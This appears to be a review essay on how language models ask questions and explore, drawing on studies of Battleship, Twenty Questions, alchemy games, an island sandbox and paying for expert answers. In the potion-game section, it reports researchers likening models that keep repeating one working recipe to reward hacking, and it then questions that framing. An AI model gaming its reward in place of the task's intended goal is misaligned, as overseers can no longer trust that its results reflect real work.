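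Suppose the best square has a 40% chance of a hit, and a question would raise this to 50% on average. The program multiplies 50% by 0.95 to get 47.5%, which is more than 40%, so it asks. If the question would raise the chance only to 42%, the product is 39.9%, and the program fires. The factor of 0.95 slightly discourages asking, but the researchers set it, so it doesn't measure how much reward a model would give up for information.

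These are the targeting scores with each kind of help.

| | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| Program picks questions | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| Program picks shots | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| Program picks both | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| Program also decides when to ask | 0.764 | 0.782 | not tested |

Better questions alone hardly helped the weaker models. Scout's average information gain nearly doubled, from 0.242 to 0.469 bits, and its redundant questions almost disappeared, yet its score rose by less than 0.03. When Scout chose its own questions but the program aimed the shots, the score rose by 0.32. Scout's own questions were useful, since the same aiming program scores only 0.614 without any answers. Scout was collecting information but failing to use it, much as models with little reasoning misread their own evidence in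 the button game.

With all three kinds of help, Scout and GPT-4o beat people in more than 80% of matched games and beat unaided GPT-5 in about two thirds. Scout cost about 1% as much to run as GPT-5. The program also improved both models' results at Guess Who?, a game of identifying a hidden character. In the full Battleship version, the model only suggests questions, while the program decides whether to ask, which question to use and where to fire. The result therefore shows how to build a good player, but not that the model itself seeks information.

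The full version used almost all of its 15 questions, as we would expect when asking carries almost no penalty. The program without questions needed 28.8 shots per game and Scout with full help needed 21.0, so 15 questions saved about eight shots, or roughly half a miss each. At the 10 cents that people lost per miss, a rough estimate is that a well-chosen question was worth about 5 cents on average.

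Charging for questions could turn the game into a test of giving up reward for information. If each question cost 10 cents, buying all 15 would cost $1.50 and save only about 80 cents. The first few might save more than they cost, but a Captain who understood the odds and still bought all 15 would be giving up money for information.

### Twenty Questions

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) includes Twenty Questions in a larger set of tests of whether models can find out what they need to know. One model has 20 turns to identify a hidden target, such as an animal, a food or an everyday object. Another model answers yes or no, or indicates that neither quite fits. As in Battleship, asking a question carries no penalty and unused turns earn no reward.

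The guessing model doesn't see a list of possible targets. The researchers score its questions after the game using a pool of candidates, which contains 405 for the more varied set of targets. Nine even splits are enough to single out one of 405 candidates, so 20 turns is generous for a player who can divide the possibilities well.

Less uncertainty remains late in the game, so Huang and colleagues divide each question's expected information gain by the uncertainty that remains before it is asked. With 16 equally likely candidates, a question that splits them evenly removes 1 of 4 bits and scores 0.25. With two equally likely candidates left, a question that tells them apart removes the only remaining bit and scores 1. To check the measure, they showed one person 200 pairs of questions and asked which question in each pair would better narrow the possibilities. The person chose the higher-scoring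 question 76.5% of the time.

Models that asked more informative questions generally identified more targets, but some models with similar question scores found the target at considerably different rates. To find out why, the researchers gave several models the same finished set of questions and answers and asked each to name the target. Stronger models did better, so as in Battleship, asking good questions and using the answers are separate skills.

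The models made most of their progress early. Their first questions ruled out large groups of candidates, but later ones often failed to separate the similar candidates that remained. For example, a model might establish that the target is a large wild cat, then struggle to find a question that separates leopards from jaguars. Later questions were also more likely to have no clear yes-or-no answer, though stronger models could still learn something from an unclear reply.

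Mistakes by the answering model explain few of the failures. The guesser failed in 72% of 111 audited games, but only one of the 111 contained an identifiable wrong answer.

### Stopping too early and asking too long

Twenty Questions reveals little about how much information a model treats as enough, because the game gives it no reason to stop before it has found the target. Huang and colleagues studied stopping in their more structured tasks, where they could calculate exactly when a model had enough information to determine the answer.

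In the logic task, the model gets a set of rules and some facts about a person called Alice, and has to work out whether she has a certain trait. It can ask for one missing fact at a time, and answers when it is ready. In one of the gene tasks, the model has to predict whether a particular gene will end up active, and it can ask about the starting state of other genes. The table covers problems in which a model may need up to three missing facts. "Had enough" is the share of games in which the model had enough information by the time it answered. "Kept asking" is the share in which it asked for more after it had enough.

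| | Logic: had enough | Logic: kept asking | Genes: had enough | Genes: kept asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 81.5% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.8% | 79.0% | 37.5% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.0% | 29.0% | 95.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 27.0% | 29.5% | 1.5% |

GPT-5 looks thorough in the logic task and hasty in the gene task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the opposite pattern. Either task alone might have suggested that one model is more inquisitive than the other. The reversal suggests that the results depend more on how well each model understands the problem than on a general tendency to seek information.

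Models that kept asking questions after the answer was settled, like the children in the blicket task, may not have realized they had enough information. In math problems, where it is usually easier to see whether a number is missing, GPT-5 mini kept asking after it had enough information in less than 1% of games, even though it could still have asked about irrelevant quantities. If it wanted extra facts for their own sake, we would expect it to have asked about those quantities more often.

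The prompts may also have contributed. The logic prompts included a warning that the initial facts were insufficient and required the model to ask questions before answering. The mathematics prompt had no such warning and encouraged the model to use fewer turns. The model may therefore have asked unnecessary questions in the logic task because the prompts required it to ask.

Many models stopped too soon despite the warning. When Huang and colleagues gave models logic problems with two missing facts and asked how many were missing, the models guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. This fits the simple explanation that models stopped early because they thought they already had what they needed.

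### Questions that no task requires

In these games, players are meant to ask questions, and the answers help them win. A question that a model asks when nothing requires it might seem better evidence of curiosity.

*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) tested this with 70 statements that leave room for a follow-up question, such as "A guest walked straight into the kitchen at someone's house." It defines a model's curiosity rate as how often the model responds with a question that seeks information. The prompt described the model as a curious agent interested in cultural awareness but didn't tell it to ask anything.

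With the prompt alone, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, asked no questions. A version trained with adapters, which are small trainable parts added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, asked questions in 75% of cases. A version in which training could change all the weights did so in only 20%. That version often began with "I am interested in" but then asked nothing, so a model can express interest without trying to learn more.

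The training explains much of the increase. Borah and colleagues collected questions that people had posted online, had GPT-4o write a conversational statement to come before each one, and trained the model to follow such statements with a question. The test also presents a statement and checks whether a question follows, so the 75% mainly shows that the model learned the pattern. The two training methods are also hard to compare, because the adapter version was trained only on Reddit questions, while the other was also trained on questions from Yahoo! Answers.

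The rest of the study compares questions that models wrote on request with questions that people from 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers. The models' questions varied less from country to country. This is useful evidence about style, but writing a question on request doesn't show any wish to know the answer.

*What Makes a Question Curious?* looks at real conversations instead. It counts a question as curiosity-oriented if it reveals a gap in knowledge, asks for an explanation, opens up other possibilities, examines assumptions, considers another person's view or imagines different circumstances. Examples include "Why did this happen?" and "What assumptions are you making?" The definition excludes questions that help with the task or keep the conversation going, such as "What format should I use?" and "Would you like me to continue?"

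Across four collections of conversations, 17% to 28% of the questions that chatbots asked users were curiosity-oriented. These percentages don't show how often chatbots ask such questions, because they exclude replies without a question. GPT-5 mini classified the questions, and it agreed with human judges in 92% of cases on whether a question was curiosity-oriented. Such questions were most common when users were discussing research, arguing a point or studying.

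### Why asking a user is weak evidence of wanting to know

*What Makes a Question Curious?* uses "model curiosity" only for observable behaviour and makes no claim about a model's internal states. That caution matters because some questions on its list are mainly for the user's benefit. A teacher who asks "What assumptions are you making?" often knows the answer and wants the student to think. The definition also excludes "What topic should this be about?", even though a chatbot may need the answer before it can continue. The classification is sensible for studying which questions help users explore, but it doesn't separate questions asked to get information from those asked for other reasons.

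The model also gives up no reward when it asks the user a question, and the user has to do the work of replying. A count of questions can therefore reflect politeness or habit, as in Wang and colleagues' chat with a stranger. Even people playing Battleship used the question box for other purposes, such as one Captain who opened a game with "LETS DO THIS!" before asking about the ships.

Training can change how often a chatbot asks questions for reasons unrelated to the answers, so such a change would not show whether the chatbot is curious. *What Makes a Question Curious?* reports a study of 50 people, who usually preferred a direct answer to a question but more often chose the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would make them want to keep exploring the topic. Training a chatbot to please users might therefore make it ask fewer questions, while training it to prolong conversations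 might make it ask more.

The role of an assistant also leads to certain questions, whether a person or a model fills it. In one of the four collections, people wrote the assistant's replies, and the share of curiosity-oriented questions was within the same 17% to 28% range. Some of those people may have been curious about the answers, but they were also writing what they thought a good assistant would say.

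## Exploring without a set target: element-combining games

Element-combining games, unlike Battleship and Twenty Questions, give the player no particular target to find. The player picks things to combine, sees whether the combination works and decides what to try next. These choices can show what the player explores on its own.

### 500 tries at Little Alchemy 2

Little Alchemy 2 is an online game that starts with four elements: water, fire, earth and air. Combining two elements sometimes creates a new one, which the player can then use in other combinations. For example, fire and earth make lava, and clay and life make a human. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs create anything.

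Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analyzed games played online by 29,493 people. They earned nothing for their discoveries and could stop whenever they liked. On average, the players tried 158 combinations and found 51 elements.

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, gave the game to five language models and compared them with the same players. Each model had 500 trials, and its prompt included the rules, the elements it had so far and the results of its earlier trials.

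| Player | Elements discovered |
|---|---|
| o1 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| People, within 500 trials | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |

These results date from early 2025, and all five models are now far behind the leading ones. The two that beat people, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models.

The comparison favours the models, because 90% of the people stopped before 500 trials. Brändle and colleagues also made a smaller version called Tiny Alchemy and paid 97 people for each new element they found. They averaged 466 trials and found an average of 89 elements, about as many as DeepSeek-R1 found in the original game. The two games have different recipes, but the result suggests that 42 underestimates how many elements people can find in 500 trials.

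### Empowerment and uncertainty

Pan and colleagues wanted to know how players decide what to combine. Following Brändle and colleagues, they considered two strategies.

One strategy is to seek empowerment, which here means creating elements that can be used in many further combinations. In Little Alchemy 2, a human is much more empowering than an alien because it can lead to 83 other elements, while an alien can lead to only one.

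Players don't know the recipes in advance, so Brändle and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate which pairs would work and what they would create. For a pair A and B,

empowerment(A, B) = P(pair works) × Σᵢ P(result is i) × E(i)

where E(i) is the number of elements that element i can lead to. Suppose a pair has a 50% chance of working, and if it works, it has an 80% chance of making a human and a 20% chance of making an alien. Its empowerment is 0.5 × (0.8 × 83 + 0.2 × 1) = 33.3. Pan and colleagues started from these estimates, then raised the values of elements that had just produced something new and slightly lowered the values of those that had failed.

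The other strategy is to use elements that one has rarely tried, a form of directed exploration. The uncertainty of an element is

U = √(log T / (t + 1))

where T is the number of trials so far and t is how often the player has used the element. After 100 trials, an element the player has never used scores 2.15, and one the player has used eight times scores 0.72. A player who seeks uncertainty will try the alien because it is unfamiliar. A player who seeks empowerment will leave it alone if it seems unlikely to lead anywhere.

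Seeking empowerment is the better way to collect many elements, but it is not obviously more curious. Trying the alien to see what it does is curious, even if it is unlikely to raise the player's total. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, which compares adults and children playing Little Alchemy, cites earlier research in which children sought out uncertainty more than adults did, and few people would call children less curious for that.

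### Most models did not look ahead

To separate the two strategies, Pan and colleagues recorded which of the available elements the player chose on each trial. They fitted an equation that predicts these choices from uncertainty, empowerment and the trial number. The weight on empowerment shows how much empowerment helps to predict a choice when uncertainty stays the same, and vice versa.

People's choices reflected both uncertainty and empowerment. Most models relied on uncertainty and had empowerment weights close to zero. The exception was o1, which weighted both more heavily than people did. The result for DeepSeek-R1 is unclear because the paper describes both of its weights as "stronger/weaker", apparently an unfilled placeholder.

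The models' apparent preference for uncertainty may instead reflect random choices, which can look like directed exploration, as in the slot-machine task. Brändle and colleagues found that their analysis could not fully distinguish uncertainty-guided choices from random ones. In Pan and colleagues' study, raising the temperature increased the weight on uncertainty but not on empowerment, which fits this explanation.

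Weaker models also wasted many trials repeating pairs, which can't produce anything new because recipes never change. Pan and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to check its past attempts and think further ahead. It found 43 elements on average, which was not a significant improvement. But they ran only five games per setting in the main experiment, and a test of that size could easily miss a real gain.

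The high empowerment weight for o1 may simply reflect skill at guessing which pairs work. A pair that doesn't work has no empowerment, so a player with this skill will appear to seek empowerment even without thinking about later combinations. Brändle and colleagues checked for this by comparing each pair a person chose with an alternative that had the same outcome, success or failure, and found that empowerment still predicted people's choices. Pan and colleagues report no such check for the models.

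### Do models "think too fast"?

The claim in the paper's title comes partly from an analysis of the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B. Pan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer, a small network that splits the layer's activity into units that may be easier to interpret. They then looked for the units that best matched uncertainty, empowerment and the model's choices.

The best match for uncertainty was in layer 2 (correlation 0.73), and the best match for empowerment was in layer 72 (0.55). The unit that best predicted the model's choices was in layer 1. Pan and colleagues infer that the model chooses too early, before it has processed empowerment.

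This evidence is weak. Uncertainty depends on how often the player has used an element, which the model can read from the trial history in its prompt. Empowerment depends on what an element means and what it could create, so we would expect it to appear in later layers even if the model used both. The unit in layer 1 could also be tracking something that correlates with being chosen, such as how often the element's name appears in the prompt, rather than the decision itself.

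One of Pan and colleagues' experiments also counts against their explanation. When they switched off the empowerment unit, the model's choices depended even less on empowerment. If the model had already decided before the unit acted, switching the unit off could not have changed those choices. Strengthening the unit did not improve the model's score, so late processing is not the whole problem.

The other interventions are harder to interpret. Switching off the uncertainty unit made most of the model's answers invalid, so that unit seems to matter for playing the game at all. In the smaller Llama model, empowerment again appeared later than uncertainty, but switching off the empowerment unit had little effect.

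The comparison between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 is better evidence that thinking longer helps. DeepSeek-R1 wrote much more than GPT-4o before each choice, especially about which pairs to try and what they might create, and it found more than twice as many elements. But the two models had different training, so longer thinking may not explain the whole gap.

### Exploring or remembering?

A model might also do well because it learned the recipes in training, so it could find many elements without exploring. People had downloaded Little Alchemy 2 more than ten million times by August 2021, and fans have posted full lists of its recipes online. Pan and colleagues did not test whether o1 had memorized the recipes, so we can't tell how much of its score came from memory. Some of the human players may have looked up recipes too.

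Brändle and colleagues tested how much people rely on what they already know. Their game Tiny Pixels kept the recipes of Tiny Alchemy but scrambled the pictures and replaced the names with nonsense words such as "Vode" and "Flut". Its 98 players averaged 159 trials and 28 elements, compared with 466 trials and 89 elements in Tiny Alchemy. They showed no sign of seeking empowerment. People can only look ahead in this way when they have some idea of what an element might do.

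Nonsense names would stop a model from using memorized recipes, but also from using the general knowledge that helps people explore. If o1 did worse with such names, we wouldn't know which loss was responsible. A better test would keep the familiar names and use new, sensible recipes that nobody had published, so that the model could still use general knowledge but not memorized recipes.

*Connect the Dots* (2026) includes a game with no link between the elements' names and their recipes, and the prompt contains a warning not to guess from the names. However, the model has to create a particular element, so the game tests how well the model searches for a target.

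Newer models have done well in other games with unfamiliar rules. In *Reason to Play* (2026), reasoning models needed about as many steps as people to win levels for the first time. In *DiG-bench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49 on the levels that both completed. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a game about discovering chemical recipes, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the best human score, though it took three attempts on average and the person took one. These results suggest that the low scores in Pan and colleagues' study are out of date, but they don't show what newer models would choose to explore, because the games all have a set objective.

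### Choosing which potion to learn

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a different alchemy game, in which players choose their own goals. The researchers shuffled the recipes so a model could not know them from training.

The player sees six potions, each of which needs two or four ingredients in the right order. A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible sequences, and a four-ingredient potion has 24. On each trial, the player picks ingredients for one potion and learns whether the flask has filled. The potion is assigned for the first 12 trials, which are practice, and the player chooses it for the next 144. A surprise test then measures how many recipes the player has learned.

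The 175 human participants received no extra money or course credit for learning the recipes. Each of five models played 50 times, with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning. The table shows the averages. "Variety" is the entropy of the player's choices, converted here to bits. It ranges from 0, when a player always chooses the same potion, to 2.58, when a player chooses all six equally often.

| | Flasks filled in free trials | Correct in surprise test | Repeated previous potion | Variety (bits) |
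|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 2.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 2.18 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.17 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 2.03 |

GPT-5 and Qwen typically found one recipe and kept using it. Their median test score was 17%, the score a player who knows one recipe out of six would get. Claude also stuck to one potion, but it rarely found the recipe. In every run, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list.

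Gemini was the main exception, repeating itself about as often as people did and learning nearly every recipe. Centaur, the model trained on human choices, changed potions often but learned little, so varied choices don't guarantee useful exploration.

The researchers would have missed much of this if they had assigned goals. Telling GPT-5 which potion to make each time would have shown how well it finds recipes, but not that it tends to stop at one when it can choose.

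When asked to reason before choosing, GPT-5 repeated its previous potion even more often, 98% of the time, while Qwen's rate fell to 69% and Gemini's to 30%. Replacing the potions and ingredients with nonsense words made little difference. In a further test, GPT-5.4 played on a website like the one people had used. It repeated its previous potion 84% of the time and often kept trying ingredients that had already failed.

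### What repeating a potion can tell us

Molinaro and colleagues compare the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen to reward hacking, because the models kept using a known solution to get positive feedback. But the prompt describes a game "where you create potions by combining ingredients" and doesn't mention learning all six. If a model treats filling flasks as the goal, its best strategy is to repeat a recipe that works.

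Claude's behaviour needs another explanation, since its recipe usually didn't work. In a second game, players earned points by filling nets with one kind of sea animal, and switching to another kind often earned more points. Claude switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each. It may have repeated its recipe in the potion game because it generally tends to stick with its first choice, rather than because it lacked interest in the other recipes.

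People's more varied choices are not clear evidence of curiosity either. The students may have varied their potions because making the same one 144 times is boring, or because they suspected that a test was coming. Many also kept cycling through recipes they had already learned, which gave them practice but no new information.

Even so, the game comes close to testing whether players give up reward for information. Once a player knows one recipe, trying another potion can't increase the number of full flasks, because the known recipe works every time. A player who tries the 12 sequences for a new two-ingredient potion in random order, without repeating any, will get an average of 5.5 empty flasks before finding the right one. For a four-ingredient potion, the average is 11.5.

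In the original experiment, players got nothing for a full flask except the satisfaction of success. Researchers could award a point for each full flask and tell players that no test would follow. A player who knew one recipe but kept looking for others would then be giving up points for non-instrumental information.

### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave models even more freedom. They placed agents powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents could move, jump, and carry or throw objects, but had no assigned task. Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours there. The island reset every hour, but the agents kept their notes.

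The agents built towers, climbed hills, invented sports and tested how the island worked. One noticed that throwing the rock created new cubes, then repeated the throw several times to check. Later, it spent hours arranging objects into different patterns. Another agent never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its time making pictures out of cubes.

Some of what the agents learned was useful later. Cloos and colleagues gave them four tasks, such as building the tallest possible tower, and they generally did better than new agents. Deleting an agent's notes on a technique made the agent worse at the task that required it, but performance improved when a false belief was deleted from the notes.

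All thirteen agents had a file that described them as curious and easily bored, and a program prompted them to continue whenever they stopped, so they were not exploring entirely on their own initiative. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without that description, which is a fairer test of what the model does by default. An agent could respond to the prompts by doing nothing, and some occasionally sent only a full stop, which they often described in their transcripts as a rest. But no activity on the island earned a reward, so the agents gave up none by exploring.

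## Paying for an expert's answer even when it guarantees a loss

In most of the games so far, players gave up no reward to get information. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) let models answer a multiple-choice question themselves or give up points to use an expert's answer, and varied the number of points. At the largest deduction, asking was certain to score worse than guessing, yet seven models still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

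### When the expert is worth the price

A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, whether it comes from the model or the expert. A model that asks the expert loses a fixed 0, 0.1 or 0.2 points, plus between 0 and 1.5 points for waiting, even if the expert is wrong. The prompt states both deductions and the expert's accuracy, which is 60%, 80% or 95%.

A model's expected score from its own answer is its confidence, meaning the probability that the answer is right. Its expected score from asking is

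expert's accuracy − fixed fee − waiting charge

With an 80% accurate expert, no fee and a waiting charge of 0.1, asking earns 0.7 points on average. A model maximizing its average score should ask when its confidence is below 70%. Asking gains an average of 0.1 points when its confidence is 60% and loses 0.05 when its confidence is 75%.

The table shows what asking can earn at four of the six waiting charges, with no fixed fee.

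| Waiting charge | Expert is right | Expert is wrong | Average with an 80% accurate expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.7 |

A model that answers for itself scores 1 or 0. When asking the expert deducts 0.8 points, it is a bad bet, but the model still scores higher by asking if the expert is right and the model would have been wrong. When asking deducts 1.5 points, it is a dominated choice, one that scores worse than an alternative under every possible outcome, because the model gets at most −0.5 points by asking and at least 0 by answering.

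The highest charge, 1.5, is an unusually clear test because even a random guess scores better than a correct answer from the expert, so low confidence is no reason to ask. At lower charges, a model might ask too often because it underestimates its own knowledge.

### A price that did not put models off

The seven models were five versions of Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma-4-E4B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B. All are open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. Each was given the same 2,291 questions under all 54 combinations of accuracy, fee and waiting charge. Thinking mode was off, so a model had to respond immediately with a single digit, 1 to 4 for one of the four possible answers or 5 for the expert.

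You et al. measured each model's confidence in advance, with a prompt that didn't mention an expert. They adjusted these estimates using other questions, so that answers with 70% confidence would be right about 70% of the time. They could then calculate how often each model should have asked the expert at each price.

Raising the waiting charge from 0 to 0.1 should have reduced asking by 10.1 to 15.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Instead, the changes ranged from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 14.4. Asking rose by at least 12 points in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma.

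Higher charges did little to correct this. At a charge of 0.8, asking even a 95% accurate expert earns an average of only 0.15 points, less than the 0.25 from a random guess among four options. The models still asked on 20.3% to 96.2% of trials at that charge. Gemma responded somewhat to the charge, with its rate of asking falling from 62.0% at 0.1 to 56.0% at 1.5. But six of the seven models asked more often at 1.5 than with no waiting charge, by 3.7 to 15.1 percentage points.

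These mistakes lost a lot of points. A model that is 50% sure of its answer has an expected score of 0.5 points if it answers alone. If it asks an 80% accurate expert at a charge of 1.5 points, its expected score falls to −0.7, a loss of 1.2 points on a question worth at most 1.

The researchers included a model only if it asked between 5% and 95% of the time when an 80% accurate expert was free. This excluded models that almost never ask, so it is less surprising that all seven kept asking.

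### Confidence mattered, but the expert's accuracy hardly did

All seven models asked for the expert's answer more often when they were less sure of their own. When there was no waiting charge, they asked on 38.3% to 97.9% of trials for the tenth of questions they were least confident about, and on 0% to 52.0% for the tenth they were most confident about. After adjustment for prices and expert accuracy, the odds of asking were about 40% to 75% lower at 73% confidence than at 50%.

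Some of this link could come from how the experiment counts requests. A model counts as asking if it gives the digit 5 a higher probability than any other digit. Suppose a model always gives 5 a probability of 30%. If it is unsure and splits the remaining 70% fairly evenly between the four answers, 5 is the most likely digit. If it is sure and puts 60% on one answer, that answer is the most likely. The model would then be counted as asking more often when it was unsure, even though the probability it gave to 5 never changed.

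Other evidence suggests that confidence affects such choices. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) let models decline to answer multiple-choice questions. They then altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B to make it more or less confident. The model declined 66.5% of questions at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest. However, they built the high and low settings by comparing questions where the model strongly favoured answering over declining with questions where it favoured answering only slightly. The change may therefore have altered the model's preference for answering as well as its confidence.

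Models should also ask more often when the expert is more accurate. With no fee or charge, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42.0 to 72.4 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6, and four models asked the more accurate expert less often.

So the models requested the expert's answer more often when they were less sure, but how much the expert could help hardly affected their requests. They behaved much like a person who phones a friend whenever a quiz question feels hard, without considering how much the friend knows or what the call costs.

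### Some models in a larger comparison stopped asking

You et al. also tested 46 models from nine developers, including OpenAI's recent GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, with an expert who was right 80% of the time and no fixed fee. At the highest waiting charge, 28 of the 46 models clearly asked the expert more than 5% of the time, and 16 of those clearly asked more than half the time.

The other 18 stopped asking or asked only occasionally. The paper charts their individual rates but doesn't name the models in the text. "Clearly" here means the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was above the threshold. Some models answered only 100 questions at each price, so one of them could have asked about 10% of the time and still counted among the 18.

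The method also varied between models. For some, the researchers read the probability of each digit, as in the main experiment. Others chose from a restricted list of digits or wrote a reply in a set format. Differences between models may therefore come partly from how the researchers collected their answers. Still, the comparison shows that paying for an answer when it guarantees a loss is common but not universal among language models.

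### Trouble combining the numbers

The models may have failed to work out that asking would lower their expected score. You et al. tested this with 400 problems that contained no quiz questions. Each problem gave the model its own chance of being right, the expert's accuracy and the number of points deducted for asking, and the model had to choose the action with the higher expected score.

The seven models compared numbers well and could read most of the numbers in the problems. Six identified the expert's accuracy every time, and all seven identified the price at least 97.4% of the time and the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. Some had more trouble identifying their own stated chance of being right, and accuracy ranged from 53.7% to 100%. All seven chose poorly between answering and asking, picking the better action in only 58.5% to 69.0% of cases. Always answering or always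 asking would have scored 50%.

When the prompt included both expected scores, the models chose the option with the larger score in 83.4% to 99.7% of cases. Much of their difficulty therefore lay in calculating the scores.

Other studies have found the same weakness when models have to combine several skills. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave older models exam questions with different rewards and penalties. In one version, a wrong answer lost a point, while a correct answer or a refusal earned nothing, so answering could never help. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the time, compared with 93% to 99% when the researchers replaced the exam question with a simple gamble.

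The models in Wu and colleagues' study answered when they should have held back, the opposite of the mistake models made in the expert task. A weak grasp of the scoring rules can explain both results, because a model that largely ignores the scores will follow whatever else in the prompt affects its choice. A general tendency to hand over difficult questions can't explain both.

Thinking before choosing should help models with the arithmetic. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had models make a prediction, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then either act on it or pass the decision to a person. The prompt usually included an estimate of the prediction's likely accuracy. If a mistake costs four times as much as passing the decision on, a model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. At 75%, the expected cost of acting is 0.25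 × 4 = 1, which equals the cost of passing the decision on.

The table shows how often two models made the better choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no thinking | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More thinking | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more thinking | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless thinking mode was on. The seven models in the expert task had it off, so they could probably do better than their results show if they had time to calculate. In Ding, Tomlin and Durrett's *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), even a small thinking model, Qwen3-8B, followed the best policy in a game where it had to find a prize in one of several boxes. The prompt gave the probability that each box held the prize, and the model could pay to check a box before choosing.

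Poor arithmetic doesn't explain everything, however. A model that can't combine the numbers should respond weakly or erratically to a price, but four models asked much more often when a small price appeared. You and colleagues also gave the models the expected score from asking, so they didn't have to subtract the price from the expert's accuracy. All seven models still asked more often, by 0.7 to 12.0 percentage points, when the first small price lowered that score. Something else in the prompt seems to have encouraged them to ask.

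### How a mention of waiting can prompt a request

In one version of the task, the prompt said that asking the expert was free. In another, asking was also free, but the prompt added that the expert would reply after 0 seconds. This addition made five of the seven models ask more often, by 0.7 to 23.0 percentage points.

A zero-second wait doesn't lower the score, so the score can't explain the increase. The extra sentence might increase asking by drawing attention to the expert or by making the reply sound quick and convenient. Extending the wait to 10 seconds reduced asking by 8.1 points in Qwen3-32B, but by less than 2 points in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma.

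A small charge may also draw attention to the expert or make paying for help seem like a normal part of the task. But the prompt in the main experiment stated the waiting charge even when it was zero, so raising the charge from 0 to 0.1 changed only a number in the prompt. It is unclear why that change increased asking.

The researchers also changed which action lost points. If answering loses x points whether or not the answer is right, a model should ask an 80% accurate expert whenever its confidence is below 0.8 + x. If only wrong answers lose points, it should ask when its confidence is below

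(0.8 + x) / (1 + x)

which is about 82% when x is 0.1. Moving the charge from asking to answering should therefore have changed the models' behaviour a great deal. In six of the seven, it changed less than it should have. These models seem to have responded partly to the mention of a deduction, whichever action it applied to.

Reminding the models to maximize their expected score didn't remove the problem. With the reminder, Gemma still asked for the expert's answer 12.0 percentage points more often when the first charge appeared, though its rate fell by 9.8 percentage points when the charge rose to 1.5.

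In the main experiment, the digit 5 always meant asking the expert, so a preference for that digit could also have raised the rate of asking. In a further test with 512 science questions, the researchers varied which digit stood for the expert. With an 80% accurate expert and a charge of 1.5, Qwen3-4B still asked on 58.3% of questions, Gemma on 12.3% and SmolLM3-3B on 6.9%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one digit. But Gemma's rate was much lower than its 56.0% average in the main experiment, which could be due to either the digits or the different questions.

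Models also sometimes ask for help without any sign that they expect a useful reply. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* describes ProactiveBench, a set of image tasks that models can't solve without help from a user. Most of the 22 models rarely asked for it. When the researchers replaced sensible requests with meaningless ones, such as asking to rewind a video in a task about a sketch, one model that had seemed willing to ask chose them 49% of the time, up from 37% for the sensible ones. A similar check would suit the expert task. If models also paid for an expert who was right only 25% of the time, no better than a random guess, their requests would be little evidence that they wanted a good answer.

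### Tracing the effect inside three models

You et al. used activation patching to find where in a model the price and the wording affect its choice. The method takes two runs on the same question, for example one without a charge and one with a charge of 0.1, and copies part of the model's internal activity from one run into the other. If activity from the run with a charge makes the model more likely to ask, that activity carries some of the charge's effect.

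They tried this in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma, copying activity in both directions. They tested it at the number that gives the price and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to reply. To separate the effect of the copied activity from that of any disturbance, they subtracted the effect of random changes of the same size.

In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, copying activity from either place reproduced the effect of introducing a charge. Copying reproduced the effect of describing the charge as a wait in all three models, but only at the end of the prompt. This makes sense because the price was the same number whether or not the prompt mentioned waiting. Of 36 comparisons across models, places and types of change, 18 were significant in the expected direction both ways.

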